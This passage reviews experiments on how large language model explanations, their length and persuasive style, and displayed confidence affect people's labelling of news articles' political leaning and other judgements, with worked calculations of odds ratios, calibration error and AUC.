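In all of these counts, the standard is AllSides' rating of the publisher. Wang and colleagues called these ratings the ground truth in the first version of their paper and publisher-level reference labels in the revised version. The revised version's figures still use some of the old wording, marking advice as "Reliable" or "Misleading".

The revision also describes its check on the labels. Two trained researchers, working separately, matched the reference on 54 (90.0 percent) and 49 (81.7 percent) of the 60 articles and agreed with each other on 91.7 percent. Most of their disagreements were one step apart, such as Left against Center, and both used Center more often than AllSides' ratings imply. The hardest articles were largely factual but had selective emphasis or suggestive wording.

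This is the best argument for calling the misleading changes errors. If the snippets held no sign of the publisher's leaning, two people working separately could not have identified it so often. In the older AllSides collection, too, about 97 percent of the labels given to individual articles match the publisher's rating. The participants' 47 percent then looks like poor performance on a difficult but possible task, and abandoning a label that matches the publisher's rating looks like an error.

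Wang and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping the publisher's rating as the standard instead of the labels the two researchers agreed on. The rating came from outside the team, was fixed before the experiment, and had been used in earlier studies, and replacing it would affect only a few borderline articles. The two researchers had also compared the three stories in each set when they resolved their disagreements, so their labels relied on evidence that participants did not have in the same form.

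The check has limits as evidence. The two annotators belonged to the research team and may have known that the articles came in sets with one from each side, which would make labelling easier. Participants did not know this. The 6 to 11 disputed articles out of 60 are also enough to matter when the argument rests on 51 changes. At about six decisions per article, they would account for roughly 40 to 70 of the 372 decisions. Readers probably waver most over borderline articles, so many of the changes may have involved these.

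The error sizes give some support to this suspicion. About half of the participants' initial labels were Center, although only a third of the articles came from publishers with that rating. Wang and colleagues also report the average distance between labels and the reference, counting Left to Center as one step and Left to Right as two. Combined with the number of wrong labels, this average shows that wrong advice barely changed the number of two-step errors, from 31 to 32. Almost all of the net loss of 15 matches came from one-step errors, where the trained annotators also had trouble.

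Many of these changes are therefore hard to call errors. If a left-leaning outlet opens a story with a flat report of a vote, a reader who first picks Left and then accepts the model's argument for Center has made a misleading change by the definition used here, even though Center may describe the paragraph accurately. By the same definition, a reader who moves from Center to Left because of a weak argument has made a helpful change if the publisher happens to lean left.

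However, the annotators' results make it unlikely that the reference labels are only noise for most of the 60 articles. If they were, the finding that people followed matching and non-matching advice equally often would be uninformative, because noise would produce the same result. Whether a change is an error also depends on what the dataset is for. If it is meant to record which side each publisher is on, every move away from the publisher's rating is an error, however good the reader's reasons. If it is meant to record how a text comes across, the judgement of several careful readers of that text would be a better standard, and some of the 18 misleading changes might turn out to be corrections.

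## Why written explanations move people, and what length adds

People in the Detailed group changed their labels more than twice as often as people in the Brief group. We can observe this difference without knowing the right label for each snippet, but it is much harder to explain.

### How large the difference was

Wang and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a change are the number of labels that changed divided by the number that stayed the same. In the Detailed group, 37 labels changed and 149 stayed the same, so the odds were about 0.25. In the Brief group, 14 changed and 172 stayed the same, so the odds were about 0.08. Dividing the Detailed group's odds by the Brief group's gives an odds ratio of 3.05.

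The switching rates were 20 percent and 7.5 percent, so a change was about 2.6 times as likely in the Detailed group, although the odds ratio is easy to misread as "three times as likely". The odds ratio and the ratio of rates differ more as switching becomes more common. When people first disagreed with GPT-4o, they moved to its label in 32 of 76 decisions (42 percent) in the Detailed group and in 10 of 68 (15 percent) in the Brief group. That made a switch 2.9 times as likely in the Detailed group, but the odds ratio is 4.2.

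These simple ratios treat the 372 decisions as if 372 different people had made them. In fact each person labelled three stories, and someone who gives way easily may do so three times. A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating a separate tendency to change for each participant. In outline, the model was:

log odds of changing a label = baseline + 1.172 (if Detailed) + other factors + the participant's own tendency

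Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 1.172 gives an odds ratio of 3.23. The other factors include the person's initial confidence, party, news reading and experience with AI. Adjusting for initial confidence was important because the Brief group happened to start out more confident in its labels (5.48 against 5.11 on the 7-point scale), and confident people may change their labels less whatever they read. The difference between the formats remained after this adjustment.

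Whether people initially disagreed with the model was by far the strongest predictor of whether they changed their label. The odds of a change were about forty times lower for those who already agreed. Party made no visible difference, which is surprising in a task about politics. But the sample included only 21 Republicans, so their odds of changing could have been anywhere from about a third of the Democrats' odds to nearly three times as high.

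The odds ratio of 3.23 has a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, of 1.47 to 7.11. Detailed explanations might therefore raise switching from the Brief group's 7.5 percent to anywhere between 11 and 37 percent. The experiment gives good evidence that Detailed explanations increase switching, but poor evidence of how much. Wang and colleagues call the estimates preliminary for the same reason.

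They also ran sensitivity checks, which repeat an analysis with one choice changed to see whether the result holds. Without the eight articles that had received different labels in the two formats, the odds ratio was 2.94. When they left out one article at a time, it stayed between about 2.6 and 4.2 and was statistically significant in all 60 runs, so no single article produced the result. Comparing only people who had read the same article gave a much larger odds ratio, 7.07. That method tends to exaggerate effects when there are few answers per article, and here there were about six, so 7.07 shouldn't be treated as the better estimate.

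Comparing only final agreement with the model would have hidden most of this difference. The Detailed group ended up agreeing with GPT-4o in 75 percent of decisions and the Brief group in 68 percent, a gap that chance could explain. But the Detailed group started with less agreement (59 percent against 63). Adjusted for initial agreement, the odds ratio for final agreement is 3.29, close to the odds ratio for switching.

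### What the experiment cannot separate

Chance, a few suggestible people and one odd article are therefore unlikely explanations. The remaining possible explanations are things that differed between the two formats or that may have affected the two groups differently.

Most obviously, a longer explanation can contain more arguments. Suppose Ana had received a Detailed explanation for her snippet about the minimum wage, with one bullet point on the restaurant owners' hardship, one on the missing argument from supporters, and one on the policy itself. She might have found two of these weak and still changed her label because of the third. The arguments in Detailed explanations also differed in kind from those in other explanations, because only the prompt for Detailed explanations suggested what to look for.

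Readers may also take length as a sign of competence. A reader who sees three tidy bullets may conclude, without weighing the points, that the model has studied the article properly. Three poor arguments would then persuade that reader nearly as well as three good ones.

People in the Detailed group spent an average of 97 seconds on the second answer, compared with 81 in the Brief group. The difference was not statistically significant, and times in the Detailed group varied so much that a few very slow participants could account for it. Most adults would read the 29 extra words in less than ten seconds. Participants might have spent any remaining time rereading the snippet, thinking, or looking at something else.

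Both groups reread the article, so rereading alone can't explain the gap between them. It could still contribute if a longer explanation gives people more to look for. Without a bullet point about it, Ana might never have noticed that the supporters only cheer.

The researchers could largely rule out only one cause, a difference in the labels, by leaving out the eight mismatched articles. They could not separate the other possible causes from one another.

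Because no group saw only labels, it is unknown whether explanations made people follow GPT-4o more than the bare word "Right" would have. In the Brief group, people switched to the model's label in 10 of the 68 decisions where they had first disagreed with it. Without an explanation, they might have switched in 5 of them, or in 20. If they would have switched in 20, the one-sentence explanation made people more resistant, maybe because it showed how weak the case for the label was.

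To separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its content, a study would need to compare a long explanation that spreads one argument over three bullet points with a short one that fits three arguments into a sentence. Adding a label-only group and a group that rereads the snippet without advice would not separate the two effects.

### What participants said persuaded them

Two researchers drew up categories for the 372 comments in which participants explained why they agreed or disagreed with the AI, and two colleagues helped settle disputed cases. They counted 131 comments that agreed with the AI, 32 that disagreed and 23 that were mixed. The other 186, or half, gave no reaction to the AI, and many of these only discussed the article.

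The most common reason, given in 119 comments, was that the AI's reasoning resembled the participant's own. One person wrote that its points about a contrast in the article were "exactly how I assessed it". Another 81 comments cited signs of slant, such as criticism of Trump or support for Biden, and 32 cited factual reporting. People who accepted a Center label often said they found no opinion in the text.

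Most of those who disagreed thought the AI had missed the tone. "It is focusing on the policy being discussed, not how it is being discussed," one wrote. Ana could have made the same objection if the model had labelled her snippet Left because it reports a rise in the minimum wage.

Three participants gave believable accounts that point to different causes from the list above. One had taken the phrase "horrors of slavery" as a sign of left-wing bias but decided after rereading that the article was mostly objective, which sounds like the effect of a second look. Another felt that the AI could be unbiased where their own feelings about Trump got in the way, which is closer to deference. A third wrote that the reasoning made sense "now that I see its perspective", which suggests that the argument itself had some effect.

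Wang and colleagues conclude from the comments that explanations were more persuasive when they cited explicit evidence of bias in the article. This may well be true, but the comments are weak support for it. Only 42 decisions switched to the model's label, so at least 89 of the 131 agreeing comments came from people who had not switched. Someone who already thinks an article leans left will naturally be convinced by three reasons for labeling it Left.

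The question also made people more likely to cite the explanation's content. They had to answer it when they gave their final label, so even someone who had gone along with the AI without much thought had to write something, and the explanation they had just read was the easiest source. Hardly anyone would write that they changed their label because the bullet points looked thorough, even if that was the cause, because people seldom notice such influences on themselves.

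People also left most of their disagreements out of their comments. The final label differed from GPT-4o's in 105 decisions, but only 32 comments expressed disagreement with it. Wang and colleagues do not break the comments down by explanation format, or compare people who changed their labels with people who kept them. Without that comparison, the comments can suggest what persuades people but can't show whether it changed anyone's label.

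### Adding reasons to the same prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to make predictions about people from a table of facts. Half judged whether a high-school student would pass a class, and half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group in each half saw only this prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation in one of three styles. The Delaware news study lacks this comparison.

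For the neutral style, the researchers asked only for an explanation. For the mildly persuasive one, they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the extreme one they asked for propaganda and logical fallacies. In one explanation in the extreme style, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation were similar in average length and difficulty. The researchers used only cases in which all three prompts had produced the same prediction, so that differences in people's responses could not come from different labels.

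Each of the eight groups had 40 people, and each person judged 20 cases. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and the answer buttons appeared only once it was complete. After each answer, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

People followed the model most often when its explanation was neutral, and only this style raised reliance significantly above the level for the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive style came close, while the extreme style had less effect, possibly because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but neither prediction held. Explanation style accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in reliance.

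Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. A later, exploratory analysis suggests why. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in every group, but explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the correct predictions and lose 1.5 from the incorrect ones, for a net gain of 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If explanations increase reliance on incorrect predictions more than on correct ones, that gain may disappear.

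Two smaller findings also give little reason to make explanations more persuasive. People took much longer to answer after extreme explanations, even though timing began only once the text was complete. With a neutral explanation or none, 30 to 31 percent of participants did better than the model, compared with 23 to 24 percent with the two persuasive styles, though this difference was not statistically significant.

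So giving reasons can make people follow a prediction more often than they would if they saw only the prediction, and forceful language doesn't add to the effect. The Detailed format in the Delaware study was hardly forceful in tone, so it may have persuaded people through its arguments or apparent thoroughness. The results don't show what length adds, because Marusich and colleagues kept length similar. They cite earlier work in which limiting the length of persuasive text could make it less persuasive.

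In another study they describe, people found written accounts of a model's reasoning more convincing than the technical explanations those accounts were based on in at least 90 percent of cases, but did not agree with the model's decisions any more often. Evidently, how convincing people find a text is a poor guide to whether it will change their answers.

However, the tasks differed greatly from news classification. Every case had a recorded answer, and participants found out after each one whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the model. Ana gets no such feedback, so she could label forty snippets without discovering that the advice was wrong in half of them. The experiment also used the one-step design, so it could not measure individual changes of mind.

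### Correct labels with incorrect reasons

If explanations persuade people by giving them good reasons, bad reasons should make them less willing to follow the advice. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in an online experiment with 160 participants recruited in the United States. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, three styles that most people find hard to tell apart.

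The participants, in four groups of 40, labelled 6 photographs alone, then 12 with whatever support their group received, then 6 more alone. The control group had no support, and another group saw only GPT-4o's label. The other two groups saw the label with an explanation, which was correct for one group and incorrect for the other. The label was always correct. The incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

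| Group | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the advice was always right, the middle column also shows how often people in the three groups that received advice chose the model's label. The bare label raised the share of correct answers by 27 percentage points over the control group. Adding a correct explanation raised it by less than 5 points more, while adding an incorrect one lowered it by about 2. The gain from the bare label and the difference between correct and incorrect explanations were both statistically significant. The difference between an incorrect explanation and none could easily be due to chance.

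People therefore noticed the quality of the reasons to some extent, but they accepted the label 86 percent of the time even when the reasons didn't support it. Most of the influence seems to have come from the label. If the same were true of news, much of the shift towards GPT-4o's labels in the Delaware news study would have happened without any explanation. But most people know little about architectural styles and have little basis for resisting a label, whereas they have some idea of what left and right mean. With news, they may hold on to their own label more firmly, so the reasons could matter more.

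The lasting effects of incorrect explanations are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes impaired procedural knowledge (the ability to do the task alone), but the results did not support Spitzer and colleagues' first hypothesis, that incorrect explanations would lower performance afterwards. In the final round, people who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only labels, and both groups did better than the control group. The gap between the groups that had seen incorrect and correct explanations was 9 points, which might be a real effect but was not statistically significant.

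The evidence that incorrect explanations harm people's understanding is stronger. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of two people. The group with incorrect explanations scored 55 percent, significantly below the 62 percent of the group with labels only. If the same holds for news, an annotator could enter the matching label but still learn a bad rule for recognising slant, which she might then use on the next article. Nobody has tested this with political leaning.

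### Judgements without a recorded answer

Buildings and salaries have known answers, but a field experiment on proposals for social projects used an expert panel's judgement as its standard, which makes it closer to labelling political leaning. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, first described the experiment. MIT Solve runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 submissions to its 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw only a language model's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written explanation.

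The most recent results come from *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a press account that quotes the researchers' newer paper. Recommendations alone improved people's decisions. Adding explanations made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. The effect was strongest when the model recommended rejecting a proposal, so people turned down more of the proposals that the expert panel thought should advance. The paper attributes this to a loss of "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly rejects the AI's recommendation. People seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the proposal.

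This result is stronger than what Marusich and colleagues found, since here the explanations cancelled the benefit of the recommendation alone. It is also less certain, because the researchers had reported in 2025 that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. The newer analysis may use a different measure of quality, but until the two versions are reconciled, the finding that explanations increase compliance is more reliable than the finding that they remove the benefit.

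The imbalance between accepting and rejecting proposals could also appear in news classification. One flaw is enough to justify rejecting a proposal. Similarly, one loaded phrase may seem enough to justify labelling an article Left or Right, while justifying Center requires showing that nothing in the text leans either way. If so, explanations would move people away from Center more easily than towards it. The published counts from the Delaware news study don't break down changes by label in enough detail to show whether this happened.

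### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

Earlier research on whether explanations reduce overreliance had produced mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong, and did not improve the joint performance of person and machine. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues summarise the 2023 paper as arguing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits, and that an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

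For example, if a program only reports which exit from a maze is right, people have to solve the maze themselves to check the answer, and many will just accept it. If the program also draws the route, anyone can trace the line and see whether it runs through a wall. This kind of explanation protects people from wrong advice because it makes a wrong route easy to spot.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this a general claim, also in 2023. They argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Describing how the AI reached its conclusion is of little use if the person still can't tell whether the conclusion is correct. On this view, the results conflict because the studies' tasks and explanations differed in how much they helped people check the answer.

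Political leaning is a difficult case for this argument. Ana read in the model's explanation that her snippet includes no argument from supporters of the minimum wage. This is true, and she can check it in a few seconds. But it doesn't establish that the snippet leans right, because a neutral reporter writing only three sentences might also have left the argument out. Ana still has no way to verify the label, and her successful check of the evidence may make the label seem more trustworthy than it is.

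The incorrect explanations in the architecture experiment had the same structure. They mentioned features that were in the photograph but were wrong about which style those features indicated. Participants in that experiment could at least open a description of each style and find the mismatch. A person labelling news has only broad definitions, such as "strong alignment with conservative, traditional, or right-wing thought", which don't specify how much sympathy for employers counts as strong alignment.

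Explanations might still help with some news labels. If an article calls a tax cut "long overdue relief", an explanation that quotes the phrase gives the reader most of what she needs to judge the label. Topic labels should be even easier to check, since she can compare the article with the category's definition. By this argument, explanations should help least with articles on the border between Center and Left or Right, which trained annotators also find hardest.

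The short snippets in the Delaware news study also made it hard to detect any benefit from easier checking. Ana can read a 77-word snippet nearly as fast as a Detailed explanation, so the explanation can save her little time. In a thousand-word article, a model that points to three passages could save her several minutes, but she would then depend on its choice of passages. Claims about what is missing would also be slow to check, because she would have to read the whole article to confirm that it never gives the supporters' argument.

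Background knowledge also makes checking easier. DHInsights describes a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, perhaps because physicians can judge a medical argument. Regular news reading doesn't seem to help in the same way. In the Delaware news study, it made no significant difference to how often people changed their labels, although only 18 participants were not regular readers.

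Explanations can also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated the advice and the explanations to control how biased each recommendation was. They caution that real AI systems may be more or less persuasive, so the result may not carry over to them.

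For political leaning, the verifiability argument gives little reason to prefer longer explanations. Each extra bullet point is another claim to check, and a tired annotator may check one and trust the other two. Many newer models can display a reasoning trace, the text they generate while working towards an answer, which may be many times longer than a Detailed explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that such traces do not faithfully represent the model's computations. Ana could read an entire trace, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether her snippet leans right.

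## Confidence before and after the advice

Ana rated her confidence at 5 out of 7 when she chose Center and at 6 after she switched to Right. If AllSides rates the publisher as Center, she became more confident as she moved away from the reference label. Her higher confidence would make the mistake less likely to be checked if a dataset editor sends only low-confidence labels to a second reader.

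### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If Ana labels fifty snippets, is 80 percent confident in each label, and gets forty right, she is well calibrated at that level.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

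expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose Ana labels 40 snippets. On 10 of them she puts her chance at 60 percent, and 5 of those labels are right (50 percent), a gap of 10 points. On the other 30 she says 90 percent, and 21 are right (70 percent), a gap of 20 points. Her error is then:

(10 ÷ 40) × 0.10 + (30 ÷ 40) × 0.20 = 0.175

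So her confidence differs from her accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on average. Both of her gaps come from overconfidence, but the formula uses only the size of each gap, so an underconfident person could get the same score.

Discrimination means being more confident when right than when wrong. A reader who reports 47 percent confidence in every label and is right 47 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but her ratings don't help identify her mistakes. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Ana's 40 labels have an AUC of 0.58, because 9 of her 14 mistakes are among the labels she rated at 90 percent.

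### How confidence rose in the news experiment

In the Delaware news study, mean confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on the 7-point scale after the advice. The rise is about as large as if nearly half of the ratings had gone up by one point and the rest had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that confidence rose by 0.46 after advice that matched the reference label and by 0.45 after advice that did not.

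The rise in confidence after correct advice has some basis, since participants' own labels matched the reference labels more often after that advice. After wrong advice, their labels matched less often, but their confidence still rose by the same amount. If participants could tell correct advice from wrong advice, their confidence should have risen less after the wrong advice, or fallen.

A second opinion that agrees with yours is evidence that you are right, so agreement with GPT-4o could justify some rise in confidence. In the published counts, when a participant and the model had chosen the same label, that label matched the reference 55 percent of the time. When they had chosen different labels, neither label matched nearly as often. Agreement therefore justified slightly more confidence than the overall match rate of 47 percent would, and disagreement justified less, whichever label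 the participant settled on. Over all 372 decisions these adjustments should roughly cancel out, because the final labels matched the reference exactly as often as the initial ones, but confidence rose by almost half a point.

A 7-point rating is not a probability, so it cannot by itself show that participants were overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) maps a similar scale for language models, with seven levels from "very low" to "very high", onto evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. By that rule, the Delaware participants' average confidence rose from 72 percent to 79 percent. But a person guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, and if a rating of 1 means a pure guess, the starting average becomes 81 percent. The steps between ratings may also be unequal, and two equally confident people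 may choose different ratings.

Calibration error can't be calculated without real probabilities. Participants may have been underconfident at first, and the rise may have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. This seems unlikely, since average ratings were above 5 and the match rate was below half, but the scale can't rule it out. Participants may also have been rating their confidence in something other than the outlet's rating. Ana doesn't know who published her snippet, so her 6 probably means that she is fairly sure how the text reads. She could be right about that even if AllSides rates the outlet differently.

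Discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings, so a 7-point scale would be enough to measure it. However, Wang and colleagues group their confidence results by whether the advice matched the reference label, and calculating an AUC would require grouping them by whether the participant's own label matched it.

The length of the explanation had no detectable effect on confidence. Confidence rose by an average of 0.49 in the Detailed group and 0.38 in the Brief group, but the Brief group started out more confident and had less room to rise before reaching 7. After adjusting for initial confidence and the other factors in the mixed-effects model, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.25 to 0.20. Detailed explanations changed more labels without making people noticeably surer of them. However, the interval is wide compared with the overall rise of 0.46. Similarly,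 the near-identical rises after matching and wrong advice could hide a real difference of about a quarter of a point.

A larger uncertainty is whether the advice caused the rise at all. Answering a second time may itself raise confidence, since people have reread the snippet and had to write about it, and no group answered twice without advice. If answering again adds 0.4 to everyone's rating, the rises after matching and wrong advice will look alike, and GPT-4o will have contributed very little. Even so, participants' first answers disagreed with wrong advice more often than with matching advice (45 percent of the time against 32). This gave them more reason to doubt their answers when the advice was wrong, but their average confidence doesn't reflect it.

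Few participants expressed doubt in writing. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of 372 comments were about the difficulty of assessing bias. In eight of the comments with a mixed reaction to the AI, people said that a short excerpt was not enough to judge from. The question was about agreement with the AI, so people had no particular reason to mention their doubts, but eight is few for a task with such short excerpts.

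### How well people judge a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided the problem with the scale by asking for probabilities. Their participants estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct, whereas the Delaware participants rated confidence in their own labels. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

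The researchers could compare these estimates with the models' own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they recorded the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Users normally don't see these probabilities and have to judge from the wording.

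In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. The last column below comes from a second experiment.

| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
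| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap was wide on the multiple-choice questions, where people mostly overestimated the models, and narrow on trivia. The choice of questions probably widened the gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread across the models' confidence levels, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 63 percent of the trivia questions in the experiment correctly, compared with 85 percent of a sample of 5,000. Someone who knew GPT-4o's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated it here.

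This objection is weaker against the discrimination gap, because a person can overestimate every answer and still rank the right ones above the wrong ones. People's rankings were only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.6 for all three models. The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, but their explanations did not convey this information.

For the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write nine versions of each explanation and showed them to 179 other people. Each version opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. It was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or only the answer and the statement of confidence. Each person saw each question once, with one version of the explanation.

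Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. The evidence for this was strong, with the data 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a cue.

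This seems to conflict with the Delaware result, in which length had no visible effect on confidence, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person explanations of every length, so a long one could stand out, whereas each Delaware participant saw only one format. The Delaware explanations also differed less in length. And a person may well think the model knows what it's talking about without becoming surer of her own reading of an article.

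The opening statement also had a strong effect. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". To see what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the existing responses, keeping only those in which the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept a response to a "not sure" explanation only if the model's probability was 0.65 or less. Calibration and discrimination were both better for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

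They chose the cut-off points to give good scores on the same responses, which somewhat inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, which is still better than with the default explanations, but by a smaller margin. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more sure or less sure, showed the same pattern.

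Matched wording helped people judge the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model was right in 39 percent of those cases. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

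This might be less of a problem for a label like Ana's, since she has only two alternatives and some idea of what each means. A warning that the model was unsure could also stop her from raising her confidence to 6, which would help the dataset's editor even if she still chose Right.

### Showing the model's confidence

A more direct approach is to display the model's confidence next to its label. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of accurate and inaccurate confidence displays in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and answered again.

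The researchers scripted the advice instead of using a real AI. They made it right on half of the 20 puzzles, well above the 26 percent that people had solved alone in a pilot study. The confidence level was a good guide on eight puzzles, where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low. It was misleading on seven and moderate on the other five.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when its confidence level was a good guide to whether it was correct, and by 2 points when the level was misleading. To see why, Fregosi and colleagues looked at people who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. Their odds of giving up the right answer rather than keeping it were 0.46 when the advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Most people kept their answer in both cases, but high confidence made them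 more likely to abandon it. For people who began with the wrong answer and saw correct advice, the odds of rejecting the advice rather than accepting it were 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence, so correct advice was mostly rejected when it came with low confidence.

The paper suggests that participants may have sensed when the confidence level didn't fit the advice. The results could also arise if people simply follow advice more when it comes with high confidence, since they would then do well on puzzles where the confident advice is right and badly where it is wrong. The comparison is also flawed because each combination of advice and confidence used different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Moderate confidence led people away from right answers even less often than low confidence did (a ratio of 0.07), which is odd if the displayed level alone was responsible.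 People were probably harder to talk out of their answers on some puzzles than on others.

Results from real models are similar, at least for correct advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with help from a conventional prediction program. When the program was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.83 times as high when it displayed high confidence. For people given an explanation of the program's general rules, this corresponds to a rise in correct decisions from about 49 percent to 73 percent. But a program tends to be most confident about clear cases, which people may also find easier, so the confidence display may not account for the whole difference.

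Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy. This makes sense if people tend to underuse good advice. But when advice is right only half the time, as in the Delaware news study, exaggerated confidence would push people towards a wrong label about as often as a right one.

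These results concern which answers people accept, but a displayed confidence level might also change how sure people are of an answer they already hold. Fregosi and colleagues' score for appropriate reliance is useful here because it covers cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If both are right, the case counts as a success only if the person becomes more confident, and if both are wrong, only if the person becomes less confident. In the Delaware news study, participants and GPT-4o began with the same wrong label in 103 of 372 decisions. Counting changed labels would show no influence in most of these cases, even if the advice misled participants by making them more confident in the wrong label.

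### How confident models are in their own answers

Displayed confidence helps only if it is accurate, and asking a chatbot how sure it is may be a poor way to get an accurate figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. The tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to that error.

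They then looked for what they call ownership bias. They showed a model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in it when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident.

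The researchers repeated this for all four options of every question, so the "own" replies included answers that the model would never have chosen. Since only one option can be correct, the four confidence levels should add up to 100 percent. The totals ranged from 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135 to 243 percent when they seemed to come from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that one would expect the opposite, given models' known tendency to agree with users. They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence, which lowered the calibration error.

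All of their questions had objective answers, and they leave open whether the bias extends to more subjective tasks. If it does, a labelling tool that lets a model choose "Right" for Ana's snippet and then asks how sure it is will tend to display too high a figure. The results with logic puzzles suggest that Ana would then be more likely to accept the label when it is wrong. It is also unclear what the figure should mean. A reader would probably take 80 percent as the chance that the text leans right, which is much harder to check than the chance that AllSides rates the publisher as Right, which anyone can check over many articles.

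### Whether knowing the subject helps

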